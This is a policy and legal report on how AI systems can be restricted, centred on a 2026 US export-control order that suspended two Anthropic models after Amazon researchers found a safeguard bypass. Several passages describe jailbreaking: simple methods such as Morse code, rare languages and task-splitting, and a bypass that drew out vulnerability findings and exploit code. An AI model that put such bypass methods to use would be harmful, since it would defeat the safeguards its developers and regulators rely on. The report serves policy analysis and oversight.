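# Restricting access to a dangerous AI system and its operators: procedural limits and oversight

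## What restricting an AI system means, and who can do it

An access restriction is any measure that limits who may use an AI system, what the system may do or with whom it may communicate. AI developers routinely impose small restrictions, such as closing an abusive account, and governments have started to impose large ones. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and their developer, the American company Anthropic, shut both off for everyone. How far a restriction can reach depends on where copies of the model are stored and who controls the machines that run them.

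### Weights and remote access

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

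Developers choose how much access to their models to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote with more than 100 experts, describes a range of options. A company can keep a model entirely private, offer it through an app, let customers' software send it requests, or let customers adapt it while it stays on the company's machines. The most open option is to publish the weights for anyone to download.

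Unless a model has been published, users have only remote access to it. They send text over a network, and the provider's servers compute an answer and send it back. The provider can therefore cut off one account, one country or the whole service, and no user is left with a working copy. How selectively it can do this depends on what it knows about its users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in June the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so a ban on some users led to everyone losing access.

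A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which according to the *International AI Safety Report* is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can find another copy or use one already on disk. The developer also cannot force people who run their own copies to install a fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close it again. The Chinese company Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open models itself, so this admission runs against its own interest.

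Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the danger from loose copies lies mostly with well-resourced actors. Governments can therefore still restrict the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, citing the Financial Times, describes new US rules that require cloud companies to obtain a licence and prove that they do not rent advanced chips to restricted customers.

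### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Switching a model off is the least selective way to restrict it. Day to day, developers rely on safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They train the model to decline certain requests, and they use classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and accepts that this annoys legitimate users in order to keep what it calls a safety margin.

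Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A government worried about such a model can therefore demand a better classifier or fewer customers before it demands a shutdown. These measures don't work once the weights are published, because anyone who has them can train away the refusals and run the model without the classifiers.

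A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. In simple examples from the *International AI Safety Report*, the attacker writes the request in Morse code, translates it into a language that was rare in the training data, or splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Many current models resist these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones, and one public effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one unlocks only behaviour blocked as a safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

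Anthropic also says that probably no model can be made fully proof against jailbreaks. The company had a product at stake when it wrote this, but the independent evidence supports the claim. A jailbreak alone is therefore weak grounds for a shutdown, since the same reasoning would justify shutting down every model on the market. Officials need to know what help the jailbreak makes available and whether people can already get it elsewhere.

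### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

A developer has all of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, but nobody can yet work out from them what a large model will do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research that tries to trace a model's internal computations. They explain that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A single ability may be spread over a great many weights, with no line of code for an inspector to read.

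Developers therefore test a model by giving it thousands of questions and tasks and measuring how it responds. The results hold for the situations tested but may not hold in others. As Barez and colleagues point out, two models can give identical answers throughout a test even though one uses a sound computation and the other uses a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions. An examiner cannot distinguish the two models from their answers alone.

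AI systems have begun to help interpret model weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra interpreted small networks from their raw weights alone. To edit larger language models, however, Astra used code and repeated evaluation, which is a form of testing.

A government that restricts a model and a company that objects are both relying on samples of the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which officials risk imposing a useless or harmful measure if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait for proof. This is a reason to prefer reversible measures.

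### Suspension and deletion

A suspension is a reversible stop. The provider keeps the weights and the stored state (the records, files and unfinished tasks the system has built up in use), so it can start the same system again. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Investigators can keep testing the model during a suspension. Deletion destroys the weights, which are the best evidence about the danger and may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

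Deletion seems safer, since nobody can steal or restart a deleted model, but it is hard to prove. Barnett writes that training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips and that developers save numerous intermediate versions, so a company could easily keep one. He calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for restraint in AI development, and he concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained at all. His technical point holds even if one rejects that conclusion, but he is asking for proof that would satisfy a rival state. A national regulator with access to a company's logs and staff might reasonably accept weaker proof.

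Suspending an AI system leaves its weights intact, so a thief could still take them. The developer's staff can also keep running the model internally unless the restriction applies to them too.

### The system, the people who run it, and what they communicate

A restriction on the system limits the software. The provider might switch it off, tighten a classifier or remove a tool such as web browsing. A restriction on operators applies to the people or companies that run an AI system, including the developer's own staff, as distinct from users, who only send it requests. A restriction on communications limits what information can be sent or received. It may cut the system's connection to the internet, or forbid the operators to publish the weights, describe a jailbreak or talk about the restriction itself.

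One order can do several of these things at once. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, reports that the June order extended to Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, so it denied access to part of the company's workforce as well as to customers. Distinguishing these restrictions matters because they harm different people. A shutdown deprives users of a service and the company of revenue. A ban on an employee affects that person's livelihood, and evidence that a model is dangerous does not show that a given engineer is. A ban on publication restricts speech, which courts protect more strongly than commerce.

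### Developers, orders and requests

Developers can restrict their own systems without anyone's permission, and many have published policies on when they will. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" grave steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who had the final decision. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy, but an outsider could not use most of these policies to predict when a company would withdraw a model. The policies are also acquiring legal weight, since California can fine a large developer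 up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unsettled.

A government can restrict an AI system by order. An order binds the company whether or not it agrees, but only as far as the legal power behind it extends. Law firm Crowell & Moring's summary *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes three US orders against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. The orders exclude DeepSeek's products from federal procurement. Everyone else remains free to download and run the models, and no American order could retrieve the copies already distributed.

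Officials can also ask a company to restrict a system voluntarily. A request needs no specific legal power and can work within hours if the company is willing. But it leaves no order for a court to examine, and a company that depends on the government for licences or contracts may not feel free to refuse. Some voluntary cooperation becomes routine. For example, Anthropic has promised designated government partners access to certain new models and their safeguards before broad release.

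### Proportionality

Courts in Canada, Europe and elsewhere judge restrictions on rights by a four-step test of proportionality. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be able to achieve that aim, be the least restrictive means of achieving it adequately, and not do more harm than good. In Canada, the government must prove that the restriction meets this test and that it rests on a law people can find and understand. American constitutional law has no single test of this name, but courts ask the same questions under several of its doctrines.

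Suppose a town closes its swimming pool because a broken tile has cut a child's foot. Preventing injury is a legitimate aim, and closing the pool will prevent it. If roping off the lane with the broken tile would keep swimmers just as safe, the closure fails at the third step. If a rope wouldn't work, the closure passes if the repair takes an afternoon, but probably fails at the fourth step if the repair takes all summer and the tile's edge is only slightly rough.

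For AI systems, the technical facts above decide much of the result. A measure against published weights may fail at the second step because copies are already circulating. For a remotely served model, the third step is usually the hard one, and the result depends on what the provider has built. If the provider can verify who its users are or retrain a classifier within days, the government has a narrower option than a total shutdown. Without such tools, a total shutdown may be the least restrictive means that works.

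### The order of the decisions

Restricting an AI system involves five decisions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. In an emergency, a provider may have to switch the system off first and make some of these decisions within days, but skipping any of them has drawbacks.

1. Power: which law or policy permits the restriction? Without an answer, a court may strike the measure down however real the danger, and the company cannot tell whether it must obey.
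2. Evidence: what can the system do, and how does anyone know? Officials who skip this may shut down a model for an ability that its competitors share.
3. Scope: which functions, people and communications does the restriction cover? If nobody settles this, a measure against a few users falls on all of them, or misses the copies that matter.
4. Notice and review: who learns the reasons, and who independent can check them? A company cannot repair a fault that nobody has described to it, and an official mistake stays in force. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026) carried Anthropic's complaint that the June order contained no specific details of the security concern, and two of the three DeepSeek orders likewise lack detailed reasons.
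5. Release: what would end the restriction, and by what procedure? When no one has said, a temporary measure tends to become permanent. Naming a condition is not enough if nobody can act on it: under the new chip rules cloud companies have 90 days to apply for a licence, and one executive complained that "no one knows how to apply".

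## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It withdrew both on the night of Friday 12 June, within hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Several news organisations saw the letter, and Anthropic published statements at the start and end of the episode. Accounts of what officials and the company told each other that Friday come almost entirely from unnamed sources, most of them speaking for one side.

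### The release of 9 June

Anthropic had introduced its first Mythos model in April only to selected companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these companies used it to repair their own systems before attackers could find the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the programme's growth damaged trust. The administration approved 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan take this from the Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

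The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". No American company had received that designation before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Officials knew that Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing before the launch, in which the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms tried to break the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the release.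 The company-side source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) claimed only that officials had advance notice and did not object. This weaker claim is easier to believe, because an executive order of 2 June had made testing before release voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing regime, so officials had no formal approval to give.

### Amazon's report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon reported the findings to Anthropic.

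On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Two people familiar with Amazon described the call to Herrera and Nolan.

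Other accounts make the warning look less accidental. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other unnamed companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

The officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site that relied on other outlets' reporting. If the review came before the order, the NSA had about a day to do it. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that the government also ran its own tests, but gave neither a date nor results. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, later told a House committee that the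 order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

### Friday 12 June

The administration and Anthropic disagree even about when the talks began. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail.

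Over three calls, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to about six senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official complained that the company had first claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

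The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm with the models still online. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately, which formally gave Anthropic no time to comply, but users did not lose access until about 10 pm. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The US official who spoke to Axios said that Amodei telephoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that officials chose a ban on foreigners knowing that Anthropic could obey it only by withdrawing the models for everyone. If the official's account is right, the government wanted a general recall and used a nationality rule to get one. But it is one unnamed person's account of a private call,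 and the published terms would not have stopped Anthropic from serving Americans if it could have identified them.

### The contents of the letter

Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick set out how to apply for a licence. Reuters, quoting from its own copy, reported that Anthropic would face "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed.

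Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he pointed to a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The essay in the Harvard Law Review explains the difference: Lutnick cited an export rule about military-intelligence uses but did not say which such uses the models made possible. The rule also concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

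Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics and said that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Amazon had contacted the company directly, however, and by the time Anthropic issued its statement, it had read a report that it took to be the basis of the order. The government had not confirmed that the report described the problem Anthropic had to solve, nor had it given the company an end date. On 18 June, members of Congress were still asking Commerce which criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

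### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which is presumably the number who could have used it. The model had been available for three days, and the company did not say how many people had come to rely on it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker one.

The users of Mythos 5 had no equivalent. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* put them at around 50 organisations, including security companies and researchers, who used the model to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them. The shutdown, meant to keep the model from attackers, therefore also took it from some defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the cyber capabilities of allies around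 the world as "stunted by the loss". That harm is hard to measure because there is no record of the flaws that defenders would otherwise have found in those two weeks.

Allied governments were treated no better than other foreigners. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House. The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, but Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The claim about hospitals relies on his word, but a University of Surrey press release supports the broader point that users in allied countries lost access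 without warning.

The political reaction may outlast the suspension. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission saw the suspension as further evidence that Europe needs technological sovereignty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Other American developers were also affected. In early July, OpenAI was holding back its new model, GPT-5.6, while it discussed the release with officials daily.

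### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks put the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. He had been the White House's chief adviser on AI and was by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) presents the post alongside Anthropic's reply. Sacks said the post reflected what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is a second-hand account of the official view.

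| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened | Sacks: a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos | A few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models find without any bypass |
| How the company responded | Sacks: Amodei refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model | A source close to the company, in Fox Business: it never refused to fix anything, and the first call contained no details |
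| Why only these models | An unnamed official, in Axios: no other model exceeds the level that Mythos set | The same standard, applied to everyone, would halt all new releases |

To support its side, Anthropic had reproduced the findings in Amazon's report with other models by 30 June. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the tests.

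Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and the number of signatories passed 100 within the week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

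Anthropic's case has two weaknesses. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and the company did not publicly disclose the exploit code until two and a half weeks later. More importantly, the tests show only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, while the administration was worried about what others might get. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, so a minor bypass matters more than it would in a weaker model if an attacker can extend it. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Administration officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but they offered no test results. The bypass looks minor on the public evidence. The government may have better evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

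Sacks's charge of refusal is partly right. Anthropic left the models online after officials asked it to withdraw them, and Amodei argued that the problem was not serious. The claim that Amodei refused to fix the problem is weaker, because a fix meant training a new classifier, and the one that finally satisfied officials took more than two weeks. Within 90 minutes, the company could only have pulled the models. That is a lot to ask of a company that has not seen the evidence, though a pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than the order did.

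Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor, reported a further motive in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Citing one person familiar with the matter, he wrote that officials suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. This would explain why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of the suspected access, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised the issue during the talks over the jailbreak.

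Some critics suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection, and the government did lift the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, which fits his account better than it fits a plan to punish the company. Anthropic's own warnings also contributed. Albergotti argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that the government had listened when the company told the world Mythos was too dangerous to release.

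### The repair and the return

Officials gave different accounts of what would end the suspension. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the jailbreak fixed, which Anthropic could work on. An official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said instead that the model had to stay locked down until the government, perhaps within weeks, had hardened its own national security systems, a step outside Anthropic's control.

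Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday, citing press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. Probably no model can meet that standard. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with a technical background, then took a larger role and went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found its first changes inadequate.

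The main fix was a new classifier. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. This seems partly inconsistent with the official's account, although a tester can consider safeguards strong and still want a known gap closed.

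On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) reported. The partners included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government withdrew the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still clearing its wider release with the government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model only after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had produced a successor that the agency could not access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

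## Finding a legal power to restrict

No American statute expressly allows an official to order a company to withdraw an AI model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law, which governs sending goods, designs and software abroad, to get Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the order as the first known use of that law against a specific leading AI model. Whether the law allows such an order depends largely on what, if anything, a provider exports when someone abroad uses its model.

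### How an "is informed" letter binds one company

American export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily BIS puts an item on a public list, and companies must then apply for a licence before sending it to certain countries. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review the applications.

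An "is informed" letter is quicker. BIS tells a single company that a named product now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once, without a general rule or a period for public comment. It binds only that company, so a competitor can keep selling an equally capable product. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) adds that the chip maker Nvidia received one as recently as 2025.

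The June letter cited section 744.22 of the regulations, which deals with foreign military intelligence. BIS introduced these controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (January 2021). Paragraph (a), *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, forbids a company to export "any item subject to the EAR" without a licence if it knows that the item is meant, even in part, for such a use. BIS therefore does not have to put a model on its list first. Paragraph (b) also lets BIS inform an exporter by letter, "individually by specific notice", which is standard wording that a neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) shares. A company that receives a notice needs a licence even if it does not know that a foreign intelligence service wants its product.

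The section covers the military-intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few countries under heavier American restrictions, "wherever located", according to the copy published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. That phrase is Commerce's best explanation for a worldwide order, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Paris. It would justify making Anthropic screen its customers everywhere for links to such services, but it is much harder to see how it justifies requiring a licence for every British hospital.

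Commerce also cited section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, the part of the 2018 act that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision suits the form of the June letter because it authorises interim controls and lists a notice to an individual exporter as an example. But Congress tied the power to a procedure in which several departments jointly identify the technology and the public can comment. Neither step is known to have happened for Anthropic's models before Commerce sent the letter.

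### Weights and outputs

Export controls apply most clearly to the model's weights, because a person who receives them receives the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers have only remote access, so a control on the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein points out that those engineers may include the researchers who could fix the model.

In January 2025 the Biden administration gave model weights their own entry on the control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the rule as a licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury, discussing a GAO decision, wrote that the rule was still legally in effect, though many commentators took the announcement for a repeal. When Commerce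 wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, it therefore still had a control on weights that the administration had said it would not enforce.

BIS deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS removed a companion rule that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad. BIS can still restrict weights by letter, because section 744.22 also applies to items that are not on the list.

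The regulations exempt published software that has already spread widely, and Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible defence for Anthropic. It seems better suited to a company that publishes its weights, because many people could use Fable 5 before the order but did not have the software.

A model's outputs offer another possible legal basis for restriction. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. An answer that explains how to build such software might therefore be controlled technology, and the provider certainly sends the answer to the user. Rozenshtein, who suggested this theory, recognizes that it covers dangerous answers but not a French student's essay plan. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not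 block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The letter also fits the theory badly. As the Harvard essay points out, Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name. He did not mention particular outputs or identify any controlled item they might help someone build.

### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

When a user in London sends Claude a question, only text crosses the network, and the model stays where it is. The June letter treated such use as an export in two ways. For users abroad, it covered "sending or taking" the model out of the United States. For foreigners inside the country, it relied on the deemed export rule, under which releasing technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

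The case against Commerce starts with earlier BIS guidance. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology, so a brief look at an item or a theoretical chance of access is not enough. A Claude user sees no weights, source code or design. BIS had also advised cloud companies that renting out computing power falls outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

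The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, work back from object code to source code. The Harvard essay argues that if possessing an entire program in object code doesn't count as a release, exchanging messages with a model shouldn't either. This argument works only for foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For a user in London, the critics have to rely on the fact that nobody sent the model anywhere.

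Commerce would probably reply that remote use allows distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. If they do, there is a real danger that remote use can transfer part of a model's ability to a rival. But because distillation requires so many questions, it justifies limiting heavy or suspicious use and hardly justifies barring a foreign employee who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

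The critics have the better case on the published arguments, though Commerce has not set out its reasoning in full. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to negotiate, but one of its customers brought a lawsuit that could have tested those arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and, according to The Next Web (2026), asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the suit was filed, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

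### The Remote Access Security Act and the November chip rule

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. BIS had lobbied for the bill, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers from this that the bureau thought it needed new authority.

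This is useful evidence but not conclusive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot determine what a 2018 statute means, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. Still, officials who ask Congress for a power weaken any later claim that they already had it. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

BIS then went ahead without it, at least for chips. On 15 November it released a rule on remote access. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American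 arms embargo. BIS can also impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter.

The rule covers remote access by attaching a condition to the hardware. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports all of this. Even if it does, the reasoning would not have helped in June, because the government was worried about what users could learn from Fable 5, whoever owned the chips. By December 2026 the regulations had a new control on remote computing power and no longer had any entry specifically for AI models.

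### The questions from Congress

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked 12 questions, requested answers by 26 June and offered to receive classified material in private.

The members asked for every legal provision that Commerce had relied on. They also asked whether it had followed the procedure for emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. They asked what evidence showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, who had tested the models, and whether Commerce had evaluated other developers' models, including open ones, by the same standard. Finally, they asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before sending the letter, and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers.

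According to S&P Global, Kessler, the BIS under secretary, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing body. He defended the lack of an interagency review by saying that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence, does not need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy.

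This is a reasonable defence if section 744.22 is enough to authorise the letter. However, the members asked about the procedure in section 4817, which Kessler did not address in the general remark about letters. This could decide a court case, because if the military-intelligence rule is too narrow to cover every foreigner, Commerce would need its power over emerging technologies to support the rest of the order, and the missing procedure would then be a serious defect.

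Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected more broadly that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected further rules on the release of leading models.

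### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which set up a voluntary system for checking models before release. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for cooperation with developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

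A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials wanted 14.

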